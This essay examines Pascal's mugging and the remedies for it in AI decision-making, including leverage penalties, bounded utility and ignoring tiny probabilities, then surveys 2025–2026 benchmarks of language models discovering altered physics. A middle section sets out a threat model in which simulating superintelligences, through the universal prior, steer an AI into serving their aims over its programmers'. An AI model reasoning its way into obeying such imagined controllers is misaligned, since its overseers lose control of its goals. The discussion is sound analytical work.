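Reckless agents run into difficulty even when all the payoffs are finite. The *St Petersburg gamble* pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. But every actual payoff is finite, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would always trade its winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas prove that, under some weak assumptions, a similar problem affects reckless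 agents that do not maximize expected utility.

Timidity sounds safer, but it requires an agent to refuse some apparent improvements. Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and would not trade it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. The devil offers a different plan. If the agent wins the draw, this plan saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This seems clearly better. The next plan raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the agent has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The agent would not trade its original chance for this one, so if its preferences are transitive, it must reject at least one of the improvements along the way.

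A designer may also be unable to make an AI timid while leaving it uncertain about what is valuable. Suppose the AI gives some probability to each of several theories of value, ranks options by expected utility, and always prefers one option to another if some theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. If all the theories also use expected utility, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. If a theory with positive weight has an unbounded utility function, the sum is unbounded too, and the AI is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas mention that the AI could instead follow only the theory it finds most probable.

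### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls *fanaticism*. He doubts that human intuition is a good guide to tiny probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million.

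He also shows that rejecting fanaticism has an awkward consequence for an agent whose rankings stay the same when all the stakes are multiplied by the same factor. There must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that the agent ranks any benefit at the higher one, however small, at least as high as any benefit at the lower one, however large. A rounding error in the agent's probabilities could therefore completely change what it does.

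His most surprising argument concerns ancient India. Suppose an agent would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, and that adding the same fixed amount of value to both options would not change this preference. The agent is also unsure how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option affects. If its uncertainty follows a Cauchy curve at least a billion lives wide, then a gamble with a large enough payoff is at least as likely as the sure thing to bring the total value up to any given level, and more likely for some levels. The agent must therefore prefer the gamble. But if it learned the true value by studying the history, it would go back to preferring the sure thing, whatever that value was.

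This inconsistency is real, but it depends on the Cauchy curve's heavy tails and does not arise with a normal curve. Christian Tarsney also challenges the opposition to fanaticism in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), arguing that no one can satisfy the intuitions behind it in full generality.

These arguments make it hard to claim that a rational agent must ignore long shots, but they are less convincing as a reason to build an AI that pursues them. Wilkinson's gambles have stated probabilities, whereas an AI would have to estimate for itself whether the chance of some exotic physics is 10⁻⁹⁰ or 10⁻¹¹⁰, and nobody could check the answer. The estimate is even harder to make because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue about flawed safety reports, a possible mistake in the reasoning could justify a much higher figure. Fanaticism also gives no way to choose when every option has an undefined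 expected utility, as in de Blanc's theorem.

### Surroundings that someone else controls

In all these cases a strange hypothesis has a tiny probability and an enormous payoff, but such a hypothesis might also gain influence by becoming probable. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how this could happen without any contact between our AI and the distant one. Suppose a far more capable AI somewhere runs a million simulations of an AI like ours, and none of the copies can tell that it is simulated. If our AI knows this and considers itself equally likely to be any of them, it assigns a probability of only about one in a million to being the original. The most probable explanation of what it sees is then that someone else controls its surroundings, including its apparent laws of physics.

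The attack works only if our AI reasons about what causes its observations. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to take into account that AIs like ours are predicting their choices. Finally, its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. For example, an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want would try to work out who is typing its commands. If it concludes that the programmers are probably simulated, it may serve whatever the simulators have made them want. This can happen even if the distant superintelligence never sends a signal, because the damage comes from our AI's own model of it.

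The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument about the universal prior, which *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces to a 2016 blog post. Mark Xu explains it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can specify a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. If those beings simulate our universe, a program can predict our observations by running their universe and reading the result. Suppose this indirect program takes 490 bits and a direct description of our physics takes 500. The indirect program then gets 1,024 times the weight, and our observations can't distinguish the two while their predictions agree. The beings could wait for an important moment, such as when someone uses the prior to decide which program to run next, and then change the prediction to suit themselves.

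*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests why beings in another universe might simulate ours. If they understand that their behaviour affects the prior, they could use that influence to gain resources in other universes. According to the Arbital page, they could gain control of everything that our AI's civilization might ever reach, with only the small effort of running some simulations. But many simulators with conflicting aims would have to share the influence, so each would gain less. No computer can run the exact universal prior, so they would also have to expect someone to use a close enough approximation. Nobody has shown that a program that reaches our universe through such a simulation is shorter than one that describes it directly, since the program must also specify where in the other universe to find the simulation.

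A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes that the agent should never do what the simulators want, so they gain nothing by simulating it. Another asks where such an agent would get its model of the situation, if not from the prior that the simulators are trying to influence. An agent could also reason that its choices matter far more if it is the original, and so act as if it is, even at odds of a million to one against. This seems a good answer for an agent that already knows its goals, but it is weaker for one still learning them from people, because simulated people could teach it different goals.

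A deeper objection is that the universal prior may not be the source of the problem. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that the problem comes from a more general argument about simulations. If most observers in an AI's position really are simulated, any rational agent that knew this, including a human, would have to take it seriously. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* imagines a civilization called Predictoria that bases its predictions on the universal prior. If its simulated copies greatly outnumber it, Predictoria should constantly expect departures from the physics it has always observed.

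But then the real Predictoria would keep being wrong and could learn from that, as Christiano points out in the discussion on Arbital. He considers it a failure of learning if an AI wrongly predicts a hundred times that it is in a simulation and doesn't notice the pattern. He adds that the universal prior would not become absurdly confident of being simulated, because some quite simple predictors exclude this possibility and keep part of the weight. In the earlier example, the direct description of physics starts only 10 bits behind the detour, so it takes over as soon as the simulators change a prediction and the real world doesn't follow.

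One reply to Christiano is that the AI's belief may not be an error. If a superintelligence is running a million copies of the AI, then almost every AI that believes it is simulated is right, and a process that removes only false beliefs would not remove this belief. The original AI could still learn from its failed predictions, but only if the first failure does no irreparable harm. Christiano warns that the same mistake could occur in every prediction system at once and last until a human steps in.

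## Can those decisions be protected without making the AI unable to learn?

A designer can keep far-fetched possibilities from taking over an AI's decisions by shrinking their probabilities, limiting their stakes, or leaving some of them out of the expected-utility sum. Any of these can make the AI refuse the mugger. The physicist in *Pascal's Muggle* is a harder test, because an AI should be able to accept the physicist's equations for dark energy, which are simple and fit the data but imply enormous stakes.

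### A penalty for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to doubt the mugger that doesn't depend on whether magic is possible. If one person decides the fate of N others, someone picked at random from all the people who ever exist has only about one chance in N of being that person. For this reason, a *leverage penalty* reduces a hypothesis's prior probability in proportion to how many others it would let the agent affect. A promise to save a thousand times as many lives is then a thousand times less probable, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

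The penalty still lets people believe that they matter a great deal. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could one day support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that whether they do depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived up to now. After a small allowance for shared responsibility, he puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Only about 226 bits of evidence are needed to offset that, and a human gets them by looking around the room, because hardly anyone else in such a universe would see the same things.

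By contrast, offsetting a prior of one in a googolplex would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could not supply a likelihood ratio above 10^(10²⁶), which is about 3 × 10²⁶ bits. Long before that point, the most likely explanation would be that the observer's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false experience.

Yudkowsky shows the consequence in a story. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and you refuse because the chance of your having so much influence is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to show himself sitting at a keyboard, and people in the nearby streets scream. You now accept that he may be running the world as a computer simulation, but you still can't believe that he will save a googolplex of people. He asks whether moving the planets would convince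 you, and you tell him that no evidence could. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a Pascal's Muggle, after the *Harry Potter* word for a person without magic.

A few days later, at the physics institute where you work, a colleague shows you her very simple equations for dark energy, which fit petabytes of telescope data. But if they are true, people alive today could affect whether a googolplex of descendants ever exist, so you have to tell her they are wrong. She wonders whether her own actions might be so finely balanced that they make no difference to those descendants. You reply that few enough people have lived so far that each person's share of the influence can hardly be below one in ten trillion, and a googolplex divided by ten trillion is still far too large.

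The problem arises with numbers far smaller than a googolplex. Suppose a new law would allow 10¹⁰⁰ centuries of life where accepted physics allows 10⁸⁰. The leverage penalty then lowers the law's prior odds against accepted physics by a further factor of 10²⁰, or about 66 bits. Looking around the room can't distinguish the two theories, because both predict that a human would see the same room. If error and fraud limit the available evidence to 50 bits, the AI can never accept the law, however simple it is.

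Hanson's reasoning leaves the physicist one way to accept the equations, which is to conclude that she is not in the position she seems to be in. In a universe with a googolplex of people, most of those who think they are in such a position are hallucinating. But then she has no reason to trust her telescope data, which were her evidence for the equations.

### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky noticed later that a Muggle who follows Bayes' rule would behave more sensibly than the one in his story. Suppose the mugger promises to save N lives, the Muggle initially gives him a 1/N chance of being honest, and the torn sky is a billion times more probable if he is honest. Seeing the sky raises that chance to about 10⁹/N. The expected number of lives saved is then about a billion, so the Muggle hands over the five dollars. He would do the same for any other huge N, because N cancels and only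 the strength of the evidence matters.

Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious", because you are paying the mugger while giving his claim a probability of 10⁹/N, which for his original number is too small to write out in ordinary notation. He also sees a practical problem when a belief bears on small decisions as well as huge ones. Suppose the dark-energy equations also explain how to build a better battery. An agent with a leverage penalty would go to great lengths to protect the googolplex of descendants, because the enormous stakes cancel the tiny probability, but it would never build the battery, whose benefits are too small to do the same. It would act on the new physics only when the consequences were astronomical, which is the reverse of how a careful person would use a surprising theory.

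The leverage penalty also needs help to keep expected utility finite. If a promise to save N lives has a probability of exactly 1/N, it is worth one life, and so is a promise to save N + 1 lives, and N + 2, and so on for ever. The total is infinite. Any stranger could also sell the agent one expected life for five dollars without offering any evidence, and the agent could bargain the price down to a penny by asking him to save only N/500. Yudkowsky therefore adds the universal prior's penalty for complexity. A hypothesis that takes L bits to describe and involves N lives then contributes

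2^(−L) × (1/N) × N = 2^(−L)

and these contributions add up to at most 1.

The combination changes how the agent responds to the torn sky. The expected number of lives is now roughly 2^(bits of evidence − bits of description). If the mugger's offer takes 1,050 bits to describe, a billion-to-one sign provides only 30 bits of evidence, so the agent goes back to refusing. Simple equations that predict a great deal of data do much better, at least where the stakes are astronomical, because they can easily have more bits of evidence than bits of description.

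The LessWrong writer AlexMennen argues that Hanson's reasoning doesn't justify the penalty for an agent that chooses a policy for all its copies at once. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* describes a world with N copies of you, one of whom meets an honest mugger who will kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. No copy has to be lucky to hold the deciding position, because they all follow the same policy. Defenders of the penalty answer that an equally large world without honest muggers is far more probable, and that a policy of paying would cost a vast number of copies five dollars each. But a still larger world might contain N honest muggers, or it might contain only frauds.

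The best policy flips each time someone adds a larger world, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. A designer can still make the sum converge by imposing the penalty on every hypothesis, but AlexMennen's argument removes much of the reason to think the resulting probabilities are correct.

### Changing the prior after a surprise

If the sky split open in front of him, Yudkowsky would pay the five dollars, admit he was wrong to give the mugger such a tiny prior, and listen carefully. This departs from Bayes' rule, which turns a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 into a posterior of 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky would instead conclude that either the evidence is weaker than it looks or the prior was a mistake, because strong evidence for a false hypothesis is rare. An agent with good priors that examined one such hypothesis a day would expect to wait about ten billion days for evidence this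 misleading.

The mugger has a clever reply. If you admit that you would take him seriously after seeing the sky split, you must already give him a probability that isn't negligible, and with a large enough N you should pay him now. There is a simple formula behind this. If an agent follows Bayes' rule and its present probability for a claim is p, then

P(its probability for the claim ever reaches q) ≤ p / q

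Suppose you think there is one chance in a billion that you will see the sky split, and that if you did, you would give the mugger's claim one chance in a thousand of being true. Your present probability for his claim must then be at least 10⁻¹², which is far more than one in a googolplex.

Yudkowsky accepts that his position is inconsistent and defends it on the grounds that his computing power is limited. Someone who can't see whether a theorem is true might give it a probability of 50%. If they then see a lemma that clearly implies the theorem, they might give the lemma and the theorem together a probability of 90%, even though two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. Nobody can foresee every consequence of their assumptions, so people sometimes have to revise what they thought those assumptions implied. Yudkowsky insists that such a revision requires real evidence,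 and that imagining a split sky isn't enough.

This is a good defence of revising conclusions that nobody has had time to work out, but a much weaker one for the mugging, where the agent has already imagined the evidence and knows how it would react. New physics usually resembles the theorem more than the mugging. Shechtman's alloy, for example, made crystallographers re-examine an assumption, and adjusting the odds by the ordinary rule would not have shown them that this assumption was wrong.

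Yudkowsky concedes that his proposal is "formally a tad underspecified". He doesn't say how surprising the evidence must be, which prior should replace the old one, or how to tell a bad prior from a good forgery. The economist Pietro Ortoleva partly answers these questions in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), which describes an agent that follows Bayes' rule unless something happens that it had given a probability below some threshold. The agent then consults a *prior over priors*, a set of weights on the priors it might have held. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and adopts the prior with the highest weight.

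Suppose an AI initially gives a narrow prior 99.9% of the weight and a broad prior the other 0.1%. It then observes an anomaly that had one chance in a billion under the narrow prior and one in 10,000 under the broad one. The updated weights favour the broad prior by about 100 to 1, so the AI switches to it. This works only if somebody gave the AI a suitable broad prior in advance. The threshold for switching also depends on how events are described. Any exact sequence of 30 coin tosses has less than one chance in a billion, but an AI shouldn't change its whole outlook after every 30 tosses.

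An agent that abandons Bayes' rule risks a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that an agent that changes its model only rarely is exposed only to "small" Dutch books. That risk is worth accepting for the ability to learn. Deception may be a greater danger than Dutch books, because forged evidence strong enough to trigger a change of prior could make the AI open to almost anything the deceiver tells it next.

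### A ceiling on the stakes

A designer can also leave the AI's beliefs alone and put an upper bound on its utility. For example, the utility of saving n lives could be n / (n + 10¹²).

| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.999 |
| A googolplex | Just below 1 |

Suppose the five dollars the mugger wants could otherwise do a thousandth as much good as saving a life, which makes the money worth 10⁻¹⁵ units of utility. No promise is worth more than 1 unit, so whatever number the mugger names, the AI refuses to pay as long as the probability that he is honest is below 10⁻¹⁵. If he tears open the sky and that probability rises to one in a thousand, the AI pays. The AI can also judge the dark-energy equations by their simplicity and their fit to the data, because the number of people they would allow has no effect on their probability, and it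 can still build the battery.

Most people's preferences do seem to level off in this way. Few would exchange a certain future of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people for a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² and a 90% chance of immediate extinction, though the gamble has ten times as many people on average. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* treats the need for expected utilities to converge as the strongest argument for a limit. The philosopher Petra Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that standard versions of expected utility theory already require bounded utilities.

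But she also shows that a ceiling has ugly moral consequences. Suppose a gamble gives an enormous number of people happy lives if a coin lands heads, and gives one person a headache if it lands tails. A second gamble gives far more happy lives on heads and two people headaches on tails. If the happy lives in either gamble already bring utility close to the ceiling, the extra lives add almost nothing, and the AI prefers the first gamble to avoid the risk of one more headache. An AI whose utility depends on the total amount of well-being can even choose a gamble that is worse for some people and better for no one.

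The ceiling also affects what the AI will try to find out. If it has already reached 99.999% of its maximum utility, a discovery that the universe is far larger than anyone thought can add at most 0.001%. It would refuse even a one in 50,000 risk of losing everything for the chance to use that discovery. The AI can still learn the new physics, but may have little reason to look for it.

A very high ceiling avoids this but gives less protection. If the maximum is worth 10³⁰ lives, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of reaching it is worth about ten billion lives, and the mugger's argument works again. The designer therefore has to choose the ceiling with the AI's smallest probabilities in mind.

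AlexMennen considers a subtler kind of ceiling, in which every place in the universe has a weight and the weights add up to 1. An agent could then value each life in proportion to the weight of its place, and the total value could never exceed a fixed limit. If the agent believed its own place had a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a mugger could claim to control at most 10¹⁰⁰ times that weight, unless he also persuaded the agent that its place had a much smaller weight. But no known physics supplies such weights, and there might be no natural way to assign them in an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere.

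### Leaving out the smallest probabilities

In the early eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when they make decisions. Later writers suggested how small a probability must be to be treated this way, and Kosonen reports their reasons.

| Proposed by | Threshold | In bits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | −13 | A man of 56 ignores his chance of dying in the next day |
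| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | −17 | The difference between a man's risk of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | −51 | Fifty tails in a row is not worth worrying about |

The choice of threshold matters a great deal for new physics. An AI that initially gives a strange law a probability of 10⁻¹² (about −40 bits) would ignore it under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold but not under Monton's. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who defended ignoring sufficiently small probabilities in 2019, thinks each person may choose their own threshold within reason.

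No threshold removes all the fanatical choices. Under Monton's, an AI with unbounded utility would still give up any certain good for a one in 2 quadrillion chance of something large enough. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to find a less arbitrary threshold by asking whether an agent should expect the event to happen at least once in a lifetime of similar deals. Someone who accepted one deal a second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion of them. If each had one chance in 10²¹ of paying off, they would almost certainly never win. A threshold set this way depends on how long the agent lives and how often it decides, which would be awkward for an AI that might run for centuries or make a million decisions a second.

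Another suggestion starts from an agent's uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, this background uncertainty can be wide enough to swamp the effect of a long shot, which a rational agent may then ignore. But this depends on the shape of the uncertainty. Wilkinson's agent had to accept the gamble because the same sort of background uncertainty had heavy enough tails.

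It is also unclear what counts as a single possibility. Pruss (2022) imagines a lottery that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random between −1 and some very large N. The ticket is obviously worth having, but each result is so improbable that an agent with a threshold ignores them all. The agent could instead discard improbable results only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but then someone must decide which results to discard first. Likewise, a one in 1,000 chance that accepted physics fails is well above Buffon's threshold, but an AI that divides that chance among enough specific ways it could fail will ignore all of them.

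The version that Kosonen finds more plausible orders the results from worst to best and ignores a little probability at each end. This solves Pruss's problem, because it ignores only the most extreme results. But someone can still take money from an agent that follows it. Kosonen's example, which she uses against a related rule, has two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays a great prize for all seven correct numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for at least five. At first the chance of winning with A is below the threshold, so the agent thinks A is worthless and B is worth something.

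Suppose the agent holds B and knows that someone will offer to exchange B for A if the agent gets five numbers right. It would accept, because the chance of getting all seven would then be much higher. But at the start, the agent sees this exchange as giving up a useful ticket for a worthless one, so it will pay a fee to prevent the offer, even though it could keep B for free by refusing. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for separating the small probabilities that matter from those that don't will lead either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

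Thresholds are also risky when many agents use them. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose 100,000 copies of an AI each control one system with a one in 100,000 chance of success. If they all fire, there is a 63% chance that at least one hits. With Buffon's threshold, each copy ignores its own chance, so none fires.

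Whether a threshold stops an AI from learning depends on where the designer applies it. If the AI replaces small probabilities with zeros in its memory, it breaks Cromwell's rule, and no later evidence can raise them. If it keeps the original numbers and ignores them only when it chooses an action, evidence that happens to arrive can still raise a strange law's probability above the threshold, but the AI won't seek that evidence. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that an agent that excludes a possibility will refuse every bet on it, and a costly experiment to test an improbable law is such a bet.

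Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between ignoring small chances in the world, such as a lottery ticket's, and ignoring small degrees of belief that come from not knowing how the world works. For physics, ignoring the first kind does less harm, because research can completely change a low degree of belief in a new law, whereas a fair lottery ticket's chance of winning stays the same however much anyone studies the machine. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* would let agents ignore possibilities that are outlandish, but not those that are merely improbable. An agent could then ignore a man who offers to cast spells. But parity violation and meteorites also seemed outlandish to competent people, so an AI that followed this rule would need some way to stop treating a possibility as outlandish.

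### Certainty by decree

The bluntest remedy is to make the AI extremely confident that nothing it does will have enormous effects. The designer makes large effects improbable in proportion to their size and gives infinite ones a probability of zero. Unlike Hanson, the designer doesn't claim to have derived this from the position of a random person. Critics call this dogmatism, and some defenders accept that description.

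Dogmatists argue in their defence that all learning rests on some assumption that evidence can't support. If a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row, someone who began by thinking every sequence of 100 tosses equally likely must still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, they would have to start by expecting simple patterns. Nobody can justify this expectation from experience without already relying on it, but people accept it because they couldn't learn otherwise. Dogmatists think people may also assume their influence is limited, because they couldn't make sensible decisions without that assumption.

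The assumption still allows a dogmatist to act on some small probabilities. In an election with a million voters, one vote might have a one in a million chance of deciding a result that affects a million people, and a dogmatist can think it worth casting. But the dogmatist rejects the inference from "you can't rule it out" to "its probability can't be *that* small".

The obvious objection is that this chooses beliefs for their convenience. Kosonen raises it against a similar proposal to assign zero probability to gambles with infinite expected value. She argues that probabilities should respond to evidence, and that wanting to avoid being exploited is not evidence about the world. Usefulness is also a weak justification because it would support arbitrary preferences too. Preferring simple patterns with one arbitrary exception would be almost as useful as always preferring them.

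I think the comparison with simplicity also fails because a preference for simple laws helps an AI learn and can always be overcome by enough data, whereas no data can raise a probability of zero. A dogmatic AI would be safe from the search for infinite payoffs that ruins Beckstead and Thomas's future civilization. But it would be unable to discover that the universe allows computation to continue forever, even if that were true and every experiment confirmed it. For finite effects, the dogmatist's prior has the same practical result as a leverage penalty, and the AI would again reject the dark-energy equations.

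### The remedies compared

Bounded utility interferes least with learning, because it is the only one of the five that stops the mugger without changing what the AI believes or which possibilities it considers. Its drawbacks are moral, and they mainly affect choices between enormous outcomes. Reconsidering the prior is also useful, since a limit on utility can't correct a prior that was too low.

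| Remedy | Does expected utility converge? | Can evidence for surprising physics convince the AI? | How could someone exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage and complexity penalties | Yes, if the designer imposes both on every hypothesis | Not if the law raises the stakes by more than the evidence can offset | By forging enough evidence to outweigh the complexity of a story, which the AI will then pay for without believing it |
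| Reconsidering the prior | Not by itself | Yes, but no one has fully specified when or how far | By forging a surprise, or through small Dutch books |
| Bounded utility | Yes | Yes | Only with a claim whose probability is high enough for the ceiling, so a very high ceiling gives little protection |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Yes, if only finitely many finite outcomes remain or the extremes are cut off | Yes, if the AI keeps the original probabilities, but it won't pay to test an ignored law | By charging it for things it could keep for free, or by promising vast rewards just above the threshold |
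| Dogmatism | Yes, if probabilities fall fast enough as stakes grow | Not if the law implies effects that the prior all but excludes | Hardly by a mugger, though an enemy could rely on it to ignore a true warning |

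## How do current AI systems handle physics that contradicts their training?

A designer who builds an AI around Bayes' rule can choose its prior, cap its utility and decide which small probabilities it ignores. Language models, the most capable AI systems today, have no such settings. They learned their expectations about physics from their training text, and researchers can find out how firm those expectations are only by testing them. Researchers can't change the real laws of physics, so most of the tests use simulated worlds with altered laws. Simulations also let them check a model's answers against the exact laws, which physicists can't do with the real world.

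### A room with altered physics

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 language models in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes. The test, called LongChang, lets a model push, throw and hold the objects, wait, and design apparatus such as a pendulum. The prompt asks the model only to explore freely and report what it learns. There are 15 versions of the room. One follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes a single law. In one room heavier objects fall more slowly, in another nothing can exceed a certain speed, and in a third two balls swap colours when they touch.

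Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged whether each final report was *correct* and whether it was *supported*. A report is correct if it fully identifies the altered law, including which objects it affects and what triggers it. A report is supported if the recorded experiments justify each claim at the level of certainty the report gives it. A report counts as a discovery only if it meets both criteria, which excludes lucky guesses and accurate reports that describe only ordinary collisions.

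| Model | Correct | Supported | Discovery | Average turns used, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |

The percentages are consistent with each model exploring each altered room three times, for a total of 42 explorations per model. GPT-6 Astra therefore made seven discoveries, and the other 11 models made none.

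Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in seven runs, only one fewer than GPT-6 Astra, but none of its reports passed the support check. It may not have been guessing, since a single overstated claim fails a report, and Opus 5 explored for more than twice as many turns, which probably gave it more to overstate. But this weakness would matter a great deal in real physics, because a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether a badly argued law is correct. The exact gap between the two models deserves some caution, because OpenAI made both the judge and the only successful model, and the study used no human annotators.

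When GPT-6 Astra failed, it was usually because it left its investigation incomplete. In a room where red balls attract each other, one of its reports showed that the two balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force changes with distance or whether it acts on other red balls. Its discovery rate therefore understates how often it detected an anomaly.

Some of the other models had trouble noticing anomalies. In one room, a constant force drives the red ball north, except for ten seconds after the model pushes or throws anything. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started to move on its own. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan, much as an earlier investigator had passed over the glow that led Röntgen to X-rays.

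Yang and colleagues found that raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, since GPT-6 Astra still stopped after about 40. The two GLM models used about 90 turns each and built working apparatus in every run, but discovered nothing. Equipment made more difference to a model that could use it well, as GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate fell from 16.7% to 4.8% when it could not build anything.

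In a further test, GPT-6 Astra received a prompt to look for laws beyond ordinary physics, a warning that there might be none, and a clue about the room. Its success rate rose to 28.6% (12 of 42 runs), and it needed fewer turns. If the model had mainly been failing because it treated altered physics as too improbable to consider, this help should have prevented most of the failures, but it still failed in 30 runs.

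The ordinary room tested for the opposite mistake. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36.1%) because they claimed an altered law that wasn't there or explained ordinary physics without enough support. For example, DeepSeek-Flash decided that a decorative grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push, but the ball was already moving before each push.

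GLM-5.3 had all three of its reports on the ordinary room rejected, and it identified an altered law in only two of its other 42 runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which identified the most altered laws, had none of theirs rejected. This pattern suggests a difference in skill. If the models differed mainly in how much credence they gave to strange physics, the ones that imagined new laws should also have found more of the real ones.

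### When the model knows the laws may differ

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 22 worlds of moving particles in *DiscoverPhysics*. In the prompt, they told each model that its task was to discover scientific laws and that the physics might differ from ours. The test therefore leaves out the step that Gemini 3.7 Flash failed, and measures how well a model can work out a strange law once it is looking for one.

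In some of these worlds gravity fades unusually fast with distance, in another the force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion, and in others some matter is invisible to the model. For up to 16 rounds, the model chooses where to release test particles and receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The model passes if the program's error is under 10% of the natural spread in the particles' paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 from a judge that follows a rubric written by experts.

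Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% at least once in five. These were the strongest models in the test in May 2026, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

Wiemann and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 sort 50 failed runs by the stage at which each one went wrong.

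| What went wrong | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference from data it had seen | 10 | 5 |
| Right idea, wrong code | 8 | 8 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Missed the signal in the data | 1 | 0 |

Only eight of the 50 failures happened because the model never considered the right kind of law, which is the failure closest to a narrow prior. Classifying the same runs by the missing ability instead raised the count to 15. Both counts are uncertain because one of the two models under study did the classifying, but in both, most of the failures had other causes.

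Some of the contradictions were large. In a world with ten hidden masses, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible matter could produce and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three kinds of particle, the same model twice worked out from the data that the particles responded differently, then discarded the result as overfitting. GPT-5.5 tried four equally bad fits in a row there without trying a different kind of law. A physicist who trusts the apparatus too little can make the same mistake, but these models could have repeated the measurement with very little effort.

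NewtonBench tests models on altered versions of familiar laws, such as gravity that falls off with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes 27 tasks in each of 12 areas of physics, one for each combination of three difficulty levels, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system. Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and that even slight noise halved their performance. A strong prior for accepted physics cannot explain the effect of noise, because the laws were just as unfamiliar without it.

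*PhysGym* (2025) uses ordinary physics problems and controls how much background information the model receives. Prior knowledge mattered most on the hardest problems, and models given less of it experimented more. An AI's expectations about physics could mislead it in a world with different physics, but they are useful almost everywhere else.

### How much of the difficulty comes from priors?

In the most direct comparison, *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same task with 20 classic laws and with altered versions of them. In one version of the test, a model sees four observations and must write the exact formula. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 66.7% of its attempts at the real laws, but all nine models tested scored zero on the altered ones.

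Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar priors may keep models from accepting the altered laws. But a model needs almost no data to write down a law it learned in training. GPT-6 Astra's predictions for the real laws scored 0.64 out of 1 before it received any observations. Four observations are also very few for identifying an unfamiliar formula, even for a reasoner with no preference for the old one.

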